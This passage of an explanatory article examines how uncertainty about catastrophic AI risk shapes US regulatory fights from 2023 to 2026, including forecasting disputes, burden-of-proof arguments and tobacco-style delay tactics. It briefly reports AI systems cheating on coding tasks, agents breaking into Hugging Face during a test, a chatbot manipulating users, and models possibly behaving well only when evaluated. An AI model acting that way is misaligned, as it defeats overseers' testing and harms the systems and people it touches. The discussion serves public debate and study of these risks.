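# How uncertainty about catastrophic AI risk is used in fights over AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

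## What is uncertain about AI risk, and why it matters in politics

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay asking companies and governments to slow the rate at which artificial intelligence (AI) models improve so that safety work could keep up. The heads of two other leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, quickly agreed, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help. Two days after the essay appeared, President Donald Trump called the alarm a hoax in a phone call to Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang also rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science", Scribner reported in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against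 AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (2026).

Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. That was a personal estimate, and there is no agreed method for producing a better one. Since 2023, each side in the American fights over AI regulation has used this uncertainty against the other. Opponents of new laws say that a legislature should not act on a guess, while supporters say that industries have always escaped regulation by asking for certainty first.

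### Catastrophic and existential risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm from AI, such as mass deaths or damage in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Lawmakers have had to choose exact thresholds. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, set a damage threshold of $500 million. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Existential risk, the most extreme kind, is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

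People on all sides conflate catastrophe with extinction, which damages the argument. Amodei's most specific forecast in September concerned swarms of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a catastrophe under either California text, even if nobody died. Hubinger's estimate is about human extinction. A critic who finds extinction far-fetched has not addressed the risk from hijacked computers. Franzen, for example, is not much worried about AI killing all of humanity, but he worries a good deal about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

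### Why nobody has a well-founded number

Car accidents happen at a known rate. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year and the total changes slowly, so an insurer can price a policy, and a regulator can estimate how many lives a new seat-belt rule would save. Some years later, the regulator can check that estimate against the number of deaths.

There is no such record of past cases for AI catastrophe, and the systems that people fear most do not exist yet, so experience with present models applies only in part. Experts also disagree about whether more capable systems will tend to pursue goals that their makers did not intend, and whether safeguards would hold if they did. This is deep uncertainty, a state in which experts cannot agree on a probability or on a model that would yield one. Individuals can still give numbers, but there is no procedure for showing that Hubinger, or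 a colleague who says 0.01%, is mistaken.

Nobody knows the probability of an AI disaster, and this matters to legislators because the probability can determine whether a safety rule is worth having. The expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. On the simplest reckoning, a rule is worth having if it reduces the expected loss by more than the rule costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and that a rule costing the industry $50 million would cut its probability by a tenth. If the probability is 10%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the rule removes $1 billion of it, so the rule is worth having. If the probability is 0.01%, the expected loss is $10 million and the rule removes $1 million of it, which is less than the rule costs. Extinction makes the calculation harder still, because the loss has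 no agreed dollar value, and a large enough value makes the expected loss large at almost any probability.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. This is right, and it is also true of driving, where speed limits and airbags change the death rate. But road deaths can be counted before and after such measures. Amodei's assurance that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", which Stanton quotes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), is an estimate with no such count to check it against. Amodei had been more guarded in January 2026, when he stressed in *The Adolescence of Technology* how uncertain the dangers were and said he was making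 no claim about their likelihood.

### Four complaints that sound like one

Critics who call AI risk speculative mean that the case for it rests on conjecture about future systems, not on observed harm. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, contrasted viruses and atomic bombs, which are all too real, with AI risks, many of which are still vague. In practice, "speculative" covers several different objections, and a good answer to one may not answer another.

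One objection to warnings about catastrophic AI risk is that no AI system has ever caused a mass-casualty disaster. Past failed predictions give this objection some weight. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other supposedly imminent catastrophes that never came. But the same article accepts global nuclear war as a real existential threat, although that has never happened either. Nuclear war is credible because people know what warheads do and have seen two of them used on cities. The objection should therefore be answered with evidence about mechanisms and smaller incidents. Amodei cites a July 2026 security test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable swarm with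 the same tendencies could have caused a catastrophe. A sceptic can dispute that extrapolation, but it is the right kind of reply because it starts from an actual incident.

The objection that "nobody can say whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand" is different, because the probability would remain unknown even after a string of alarming incidents. One way to decide without that number is to look for precautions that make sense across the whole range of estimates. In the invented example above, a rule that cost less than $1 million would pay for itself whether the chance was 10% or 0.01%. Economists could try to find out whether real safety rules are that cheap by studying compliance costs.

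A third objection is that the claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no evidence could count against it: "If nothing goes wrong, they will just say that the disaster is still to come." Neither more incidents nor a decision rule would answer this objection. Those who warn have to say in advance what would change their minds. Amodei's forecast about the internet partly does this, since it comes with a date and testers can measure what swarms of agents are able to do by September 2027, though the phrase "could be capable" leaves him some room. Hubinger's estimate is much harder to score, because someone who put the risk at 11% would also expect humanity to be alive and well in 2036.

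Another complaint is that "The man asking for the rules sells the product." It concerns the speaker's interest, so technical evidence from the speaker will not answer it. Evidence from people with no stake in the outcome may, along with a close look at who would profit from the rule. An interest does not make a claim false, and the other side usually has one too. Nvidia's chief executive dismissed the predictions, for example, and his company sells the chips that AI companies train their models on. Its shares fell 3.4% on the day of the president's call as investors worried about a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

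In much of the public argument, people reply without addressing the point that was raised. A company accused of self-interest doesn't answer the accusation by publishing a probability, and a critic doesn't answer a test result by bringing up the company's share price.

### Burden of proof and regulatory capture

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so a jury in doubt acquits. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States also bears it, and must first show the regulator that the drug is safe and effective. By contrast, a firm may sell most software without first proving it safe, until someone demonstrates harm or a legislature steps in.

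The United States has mostly treated AI models like software, so doubt favours the developer unless lawmakers decide otherwise, and Congress has not. Stanton reported at the end of November 2026 that federal legislation had largely stalled, though Democrats take over both chambers in January. The September warnings led to a voluntary accord between Trump and the heads of the main companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord, "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

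There is a serious reason to leave the burden of proof with those who want a law. A company that takes precautions on a hunch pays for them itself, while a law makes others pay too, including people who think the hunch is wrong and may be right. The opposing argument is that if the hunch is correct and nobody acts on it, the people harmed will include many who had no say in building the technology.

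Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run an expensive safety test that the largest developer already runs. The law adds no cost for the largest developer, but it may drive a small rival out of business. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, describes the worry that regulation will serve a handful of companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at the expense of competition or the public. Goldman also recalls how much suspicion Altman aroused when he asked Congress for regulation in May 2023.

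Regulatory capture is often used as an argument against regulation, but it can also be an argument for rules that the government enforces. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere and that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. He points to the plan to seat outside evaluators inside AI companies. Bank supervisors also work inside the companies they oversee, but they are there because the government requires it. Karpf expects that evaluators who work in a company's offices, on its terms, and who may want a job there later, will either join the industry or be no match for it. He therefore wants rules that the government enforces, though someone with the same suspicion could conclude that there should be no new rules.

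### Three positions, and people who hold two

Opponents of regulation say that catastrophic AI risk is too speculative to justify a law. Supporters say that demanding proof first is a delaying tactic that tobacco companies perfected by promoting the idea that the science on smoking was unsettled. Others say that the warnings are hype that helps large AI companies sell their products and shape the law.

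The same person can hold more than one of these positions. Huang expressed both the first and the third within a few days. He called the predictions of doom unscientific, and the week before, he had told a conference, speaking about AI and cybersecurity, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem", as Scribner also reports. Karpf is suspicious of the companies and also wants stricter rules.

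Advocates of regulation also disagree among themselves. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* describes a split between those who fear uncontrollable AI and those who want action on existing harms, such as surveillance and the working conditions of people who label training data. Many in the second group also call the catastrophes speculative, but they do so to get more regulation aimed at existing harms. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025, takes a middle position. It supports policymakers' shift towards more urgent risks for now, but argues that they still need to understand the existential one.

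### The main fights, 2023 to 2026

- **May 2023:** Altman asks a Senate committee to regulate AI.
- **May 2023:** Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- **July 2023:** Amodei testifies on AI risk before the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- **August to September 2024:** California's legislature passes SB 1047, which would require safety measures for the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.
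- **May 2025 onwards:** Federal politicians attempt preemption, the overriding of state laws; the House votes for a ten-year block on state AI rules, the Senate strikes it out in July, and Trump signs an order against such laws in December.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, which makes developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, publish safety plans and report serious incidents.
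- **December 2025:** New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act, which places similar duties on large developers in that state.
- **September 2026:** Researcher Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic in protest on the 8th, Amodei calls for a slowdown on the 12th, Trump dismisses the warnings on the 14th, and the companies sign the voluntary accord on the 29th.

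## The case that the risk is too speculative to regulate on

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from July 2024, when California was still debating SB 1047, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor opposed legislating on estimates like Hubinger's. They argued that a government should not restrict people on the basis of an unjustified figure, and that nobody had justified any particular figure for the risk, though they did not say it was zero.

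Narayanan and Kapoor imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. People would ask for evidence and, without it, dismiss the figure. Someone who offers odds on a horse race can decline to explain them because listeners are free to ignore the tip, but people are not free to ignore a law. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore invoke the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone may download and modify. Many people and companies benefit from these models, so a government that took them away should give those people a reason.

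### Three ways to defend a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a doubter with past cases, as an insurer does with road accidents. Forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that choosing a reference class always takes some judgment. In an example they borrow from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, Greece seemed about to leave the euro in 2015, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. Extinction by AI is much less like any past event. An estimate of its probability depends mostly on whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people and whether its makers would lose control of it. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but none of these helps answer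 those two questions.

Researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of an unprecedented event if they have a good theory of it. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns are future inventions and how people will govern them. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think this assumption is much less certain than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control of the AI.

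That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that an intuition can be right even if it is hard to put into words. But it has to draw on past cases or on some understanding of how things work, and they think there is too little of either for catastrophic AI risk.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Their main exhibit is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a good record in predicting events such as elections and wars. For months they exchanged arguments, with money on offer for changing other people's minds. Nobody can collect a prize on a question about human extinction, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts instead. These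 were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor stress that the estimates of an AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower quartile differ by a factor of at least 100. This comparison makes the disagreement look large because it takes the high end of the more worried group and the low end of the other. The two groups' medians differ by a factor of about eight.

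An eightfold difference is still enough to reverse a decision. The hypothetical rule described earlier costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth, so it breaks even when that chance is 0.5%. The rule would save $300 million in expected losses if the chance were 3%, but only $38 million, less than it costs, if the chance were 0.38%.

Months of argument did little to close the gap, and the organisers reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. Participants also wrote down their reasons, which, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, were mostly the kind of stories anyone might tell about superintelligent AI. In one, an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In another, it looks for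 resources in space and leaves people alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Both effects are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure either. They also leave aside the reasons forecasters might guess too low, arguing that it is up to the people asking for restrictions to justify their figures.

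One of their reasons for suspecting that forecasts are inflated is mistaken. Some forecasting contests use a scoring rule with an unlimited penalty for giving zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to lean high. For example, a forecaster might think the chance of a disaster is probably 0.01%, but allow one chance in ten that it is really 10%. The rule rewards her for reporting the average, which is about 1%, or a hundred times her most likely figure. Reporting that average is not a bias, because it is the figure a legislator needs to work out the expected loss.

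### How long a track record would have to be

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past success is not a reason to trust an estimate the forecaster cannot explain when the subject is very different. Success with elections, for example, would not make anyone believe a forecaster who announced an alien landing. They also argue, on mathematical grounds, that even if skill did carry over between subjects, ordinary scoring can hardly detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

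Their argument compares two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who each answer a long series of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, and they ask how many forecasts it would take for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score.

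The number of forecasts needed to tell F from G depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. G's floor, ε, is 0.01, and F and G behave differently only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is below ε. Averaged over all questions, F's expected lead is of the order of ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score. Both forecasters' scores have a variance of around 0.1 across questions, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This must be well below F's lead for the lead to be visible. N must therefore be of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts, for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, for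 the Brier score.

These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so much of the noise comes from one of them happening to draw harder questions. Entrants in a forecasting contest usually answer the same questions, so the noise mostly cancels, because F and G get identical scores wherever they give identical answers. The arithmetic for this case does not come from Narayanan and Kapoor or any other published source. On the logarithmic score, F's lead per question has a mean of about ε²/4, or 0.000025, and a variance of about the same size. After N questions, the expected lead is 0.000025 × N, with a standard deviation of √(0.000025 × N). F is ahead with 95% probability when the expected lead is about 1.65 standard deviations, which takes roughly 100,000 questions. The Brier score gives a similar number.

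If the forecasters face the same questions, the published figures are too high by a factor of about a thousand for one score and ten million for the other. The conclusion still holds for an ordinary track record. Someone who answered ten questions a day would need close to thirty years to answer 100,000, and only about five of the events that distinguish F from G would have happened in that time.

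But Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the problem when they call this kind of overestimation empirically undetectable. F and G agree on nearly all of those 100,000 questions, so most of the questions don't help to tell them apart. By the same arithmetic, a contest limited to events with a true probability below 1% would need only about 1,000 questions. Organisers could not pick such events perfectly, but they could come close with plane crashes or bank failures. The contest would show who overestimates everyday rare events, but not whether the winner's skill extends to extinction. The objection about the alien landing is therefore the important one, and the mathematics adds less to it than it first appears to.

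### What forecasts can still do for a legislator

Defenders of forecasting point out that people who avoid numbers still make estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they call some restrictions "likely" to make matters worse. These words also express probabilities, but vaguely. Still, numbers don't guarantee clarity. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. At least three-quarters of the AI experts in the tournament gave lower estimates.

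A changing forecast can also be useful when a single one is not. In December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. Their forecast rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Some commentators were still writing then that there would be no invasion, so the forecast was a better guide than the newspapers. But the question had a deadline only a year away, and troops were visible on the border. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works for geopolitics, so the example is weak evidence that a forecast about extinction by 2100 is useful.

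A better defence is that people can identify events that would change their estimates. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day at 1%, while another puts them at 10% and 80%. If the attack happens, the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe can rise by a factor of up to 100 under the rules of probability, to one in ten thousand, while the other person's can rise only to 12.5%. A legislator who cannot tell which of them is right about catastrophe still learns which event to watch for, and which of the two should be surprised if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, since they favour forecasting milestones in AI's abilities and economic effects, provided the milestones are clearly defined. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance to "human-machine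 intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

A single probability of doom has another problem, which better forecasting would not fix. To judge how much a rule would lower the risk, a legislator needs to know what would happen without it. For an asteroid this is simple, because it will either hit or miss if people do nothing. For climate change it is fairly clear, since firms gain little from cutting emissions unless someone pays or forces them to. AI companies, however, already spend money on making their systems do what users want, because products that don't do so sell badly. Survey participants seldom say whether an estimate of 3% assumes only that companies continue this work or that governments act as well, so two people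 who give the same number may be imagining quite different futures.

### Is the claim unfalsifiable?

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the estimates lack support. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing that no evidence could ever count against the claim in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, an AI company, and they have a stake in the dispute because critics had told them that their work would destroy the world.

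Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives an AI preferences that its makers cannot predict, just as nobody would have guessed in advance that evolution would produce creatures that like ice cream. They think nobody can say what an AI trained by today's methods will want once it has real power. But they argue that its wants would almost certainly differ from people's, and that it would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

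Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about future AI systems also predict something about present ones, which is a more reasonable test than demanding to see a murderous superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite present cases, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that cheating and antisemitism are human vices, so these cases fit an AI that has picked up human drives at least as well as one with alien drives. They add that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because companies train their models to sound friendly, whatever they are like inside. Barnett and colleagues compare that reasoning to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning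 to poison everyone. One can always imagine a hidden motive, they argue, but the suspicion is absurd without specific evidence. They conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to theology than to science.

The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust a colleague's cookies because they have a very good reference class, since office workers have eaten many such cookies and almost none have died from them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI more powerful than people has no reference class. If they are right, Barnett and colleagues cannot use the reference class for human colleagues to judge such AI. A chatbot's friendliness is good evidence about chatbots, but weaker evidence about a system that could get away with being unfriendly.

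In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on the online forum LessWrong, S.K. makes a similar point about the lack of takeover attempts. S.K. argues that no present model could take over or survive without people, so a model with bad aims would gain nothing by trying, and both sides should expect to see no attempts. S.K. also disputes that all of the models' odd behaviour is human. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it online, which is hard to match to any familiar human vice. This is fair evidence against the claim that AI has only human drives. It supports the modest idea that training produces quirks nobody intended, but it does little to show that AI could kill everyone on Earth.

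"Unfalsifiable" can also mean either that no possible event could contradict a claim, which would make it empty, or that nobody can test the claim yet. The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's title is unfalsifiable only in the second sense. It would be false if somebody built a superintelligence and people were still flourishing decades later, but nobody can run that test yet, and if they are right, nobody will be around to record the result. This is a reason to be modest about the claim, but not a reason to think it false. Yudkowsky and Soares can be criticized for being nearly certain of something nobody can check, but that criticism doesn't apply to a person who puts the risk at 5% and admits to guessing.

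Evidence can separate two theories only where they predict different things. The past few years of AI progress have supported the people who warned about AI over those who thought it would stay a narrow tool for a lifetime. But the people who warned have made far fewer predictions that would distinguish their view from that of someone who expects very powerful AI agents and also expects engineers to keep them under control. People who hold that second view have made few distinguishing predictions either, because the claim that engineers will fix problems as they arise is consistent with almost any number of incidents, provided that someone fixes each one.

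Barnett and colleagues predict that AI will pass through many levels of power between harmless and unstoppable. Their example of a middle level is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but cannot conquer the world. They expect problems to appear at those levels, where engineers can correct them, and they say OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that history, but they deny that success with AI too weak to win a fight proves anything about AI strong enough to win one. S.K. adds that the best models can probably already tell when someone is testing them. If a model behaved well only during tests, engineers could miss the problems that Barnett and colleagues expect them to correct. Experiments can examine whether models behave differently when tested, so that is a better question to debate than whether the whole theory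 is science.

### AI as normal technology

In April 2025, after years of criticising other people's forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor published their own in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factory owners little gain for almost 40 years, until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread too, however fast the models improve. They think most of its harms and benefits come when people use a system, not when a company trains it, so society would have time to notice problems and respond. They also expect people to stop using a system that takes orders too literally before it is given much control. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because it was asked to get them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory.

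The essay also defines "speculative" more precisely than is usual in politics. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if people do not know whether it is really zero and further research could tell them. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course to do so. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement today can reveal whether one will happen in the next ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, speculative in the same way as the asteroid risk.

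This distinction is useful, but it gives little support for ignoring the risk. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of impact, they kept observing it. If research can settle whether a danger is real, it is worth funding, and rules that make companies reveal what they know are worth having too. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same conclusion, and they make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

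Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor dispute their picture of slow change. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right aims. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, which starts from the observation that AI's effects arrive gradually and ends up treating AI as continuous with past technologies. That amounts to choosing a reference class, which they had said nobody could do for extinction. They can partly defend themselves, since they attach no probability to their own view and had always allowed that history can offer lessons without giving probabilities. Even so, a legislator who is reassured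 because electricity took 40 years is relying on a comparison that reasonable people can reject.

To their credit, they have said what evidence would count against their view. They predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, they defended both predictions and admitted that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong. Contests and experiments can test both predictions, but it is harder to say what could test the guide's claim that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

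### The sceptics of 2026

The argument intensified sharply on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Two days later, Forlini (2026) reported that the post had passed 150 million views and complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the writer Cal Newport answers that the feared machines are imaginary. He says that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI or whether it is possible, and that larger language models will not be enough. He dismisses the idea that AI will improve itself to that level as a story futurists have told since the 1960s. Newport may be right about superintelligence, but he does not name the missing inventions or say what result would change his mind. A reader replied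 beneath the essay that the best models had scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, early in the year and had solved it by September. Solving a test does not amount to superintelligence, but if someone says superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away", it is fair to ask how an observer could tell when some of those innovations had arrived.

Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds the warnings too vague to assess. He uses a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. For a flood, the hazard is the chance of high water, the exposure is the value of the houses in its path, and the vulnerability is how badly water damages them. For AI extinction, the exposure is everybody, but the hazard is just "AI", a word that covers everything from chess programs to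 chatbots. Benthall is right about many of the warnings, which need to be more specific. Amodei's forecast about the internet, for example, specifies a hazard, what it would damage and when it might happen.

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, makes a related objection to a proposed international ban on superintelligence. He argues that no test separates a superintelligent system from the ones people use now, so an enforceable ban would have to stop nearly all advanced research. This objection holds even if the danger is real. Kaplan also calls the predictions of doom "unsupported speculation", and he sees support for his view in the July break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents finished the task they had been given and reported the results. He was writing the day after the news broke, before outside investigators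 had examined what the agents did. Newport saw the same break-in as evidence of reckless experiments, while Amodei saw it as a warning of something worse.

### What the sceptics would regulate

None of these writers concludes that governments should leave AI companies alone. Kaplan wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. Newport thinks the companies' obsession with superintelligence makes them careless, and he expects more "cyber mayhem" if they continue. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he welcomed a call to boycott Anthropic and OpenAI and suggested that Congress might act next. Opponents of regulation who quote such people on the science usually leave out these views.

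Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about government power, but their list of acceptable measures is long. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommend policies that would help whether or not the worst fears are right:

- public money for research on AI's risks, and for finding out how criminals really use it
- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
- compulsory reporting when AI causes harm, and early-warning systems
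- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers
- stronger defences for whatever an attacker might target, from computer networks to the companies that sell synthetic DNA

Much of this is already law in California under SB 53. Lobbyists who cite Narayanan and Kapoor against a law like it misread them. A reviewer in Jotwell, where legal scholars review one another's work, reads them as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws, such as the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

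Narayanan and Kapoor do oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may have powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open models. In May 2026, Thompson (2026) asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* whether AI really is normal, and they took him to be saying that its unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary rules. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, proposes a sliding scale. A measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, and stronger still if it burdens companies for what criminals might do with their products or bypasses the legislature by emergency order. Voluntary testing before release is low on this scale, and government approval for every new model is high. They also think that restrictions gain little time, because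 open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

The safer measures are hard to put in place, as their proponents acknowledge. Making society more resilient takes money and cooperation from many agencies, and the federal government has done little of it. A legislator may therefore have to choose between a crude rule for a few AI companies and no protection at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against restrictions has a more serious problem. In the 2024 essay, they wrote that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can justify a probability of extinction, it is hard to see how anybody can know that a policy would raise it. They argue that restrictions would leave everyone relying on a few models, so a flaw in one would have wide effects, and fewer outside researchers could study the models closely enough to find it. These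 reasons are sensible, but like the arguments for restriction, they concern future systems and can't be checked against past cases. By 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that it is uncertain whether any policy, including doing nothing, would help or harm, but they still believed that most restrictions on AI development make the dangers worse in the long run.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible has a similar gap, because a policy should also be good enough if the risk is large. In the invented example, a legislature that rejected the rule would gain slightly if the chance of disaster was 0.01%, but would lose about twenty times that amount if the chance was 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this calculation leaves out the freedom of the people the rule restricts, and that nobody knows how to value it. That is true, but it doesn't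 show that the freedom is worth more than the protection. Fist and Khan, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, start from the same uncertainty and conclude that some preparation is justified now, partly because the possible harm is so serious. On transparency and incident reporting, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with people who are far more worried than they are. The two sides disagree about whether a government may stop a company from building or releasing a model before anyone has shown that it does harm.

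## The case that demanding proof is a way to delay regulation

S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s and helped the company play down the dangers of smoking. He later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Green as a warning to people who want proof of AI's dangers before passing a law.

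Green's "always" is too strong, because demanding proof also protects people from laws against imaginary dangers. But the tobacco companies' own documents prove that they made this demand in bad faith for decades.

### How the tobacco strategy worked

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that two surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and that an article in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950. By late 1953 the popular press had picked up the story. On 14 December, according to *Conspiring to Fight Science*, the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose head, John Hill, persuaded them to fund science instead of shunning it, which led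 to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* describes how Hill & Knowlton ran the committee from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

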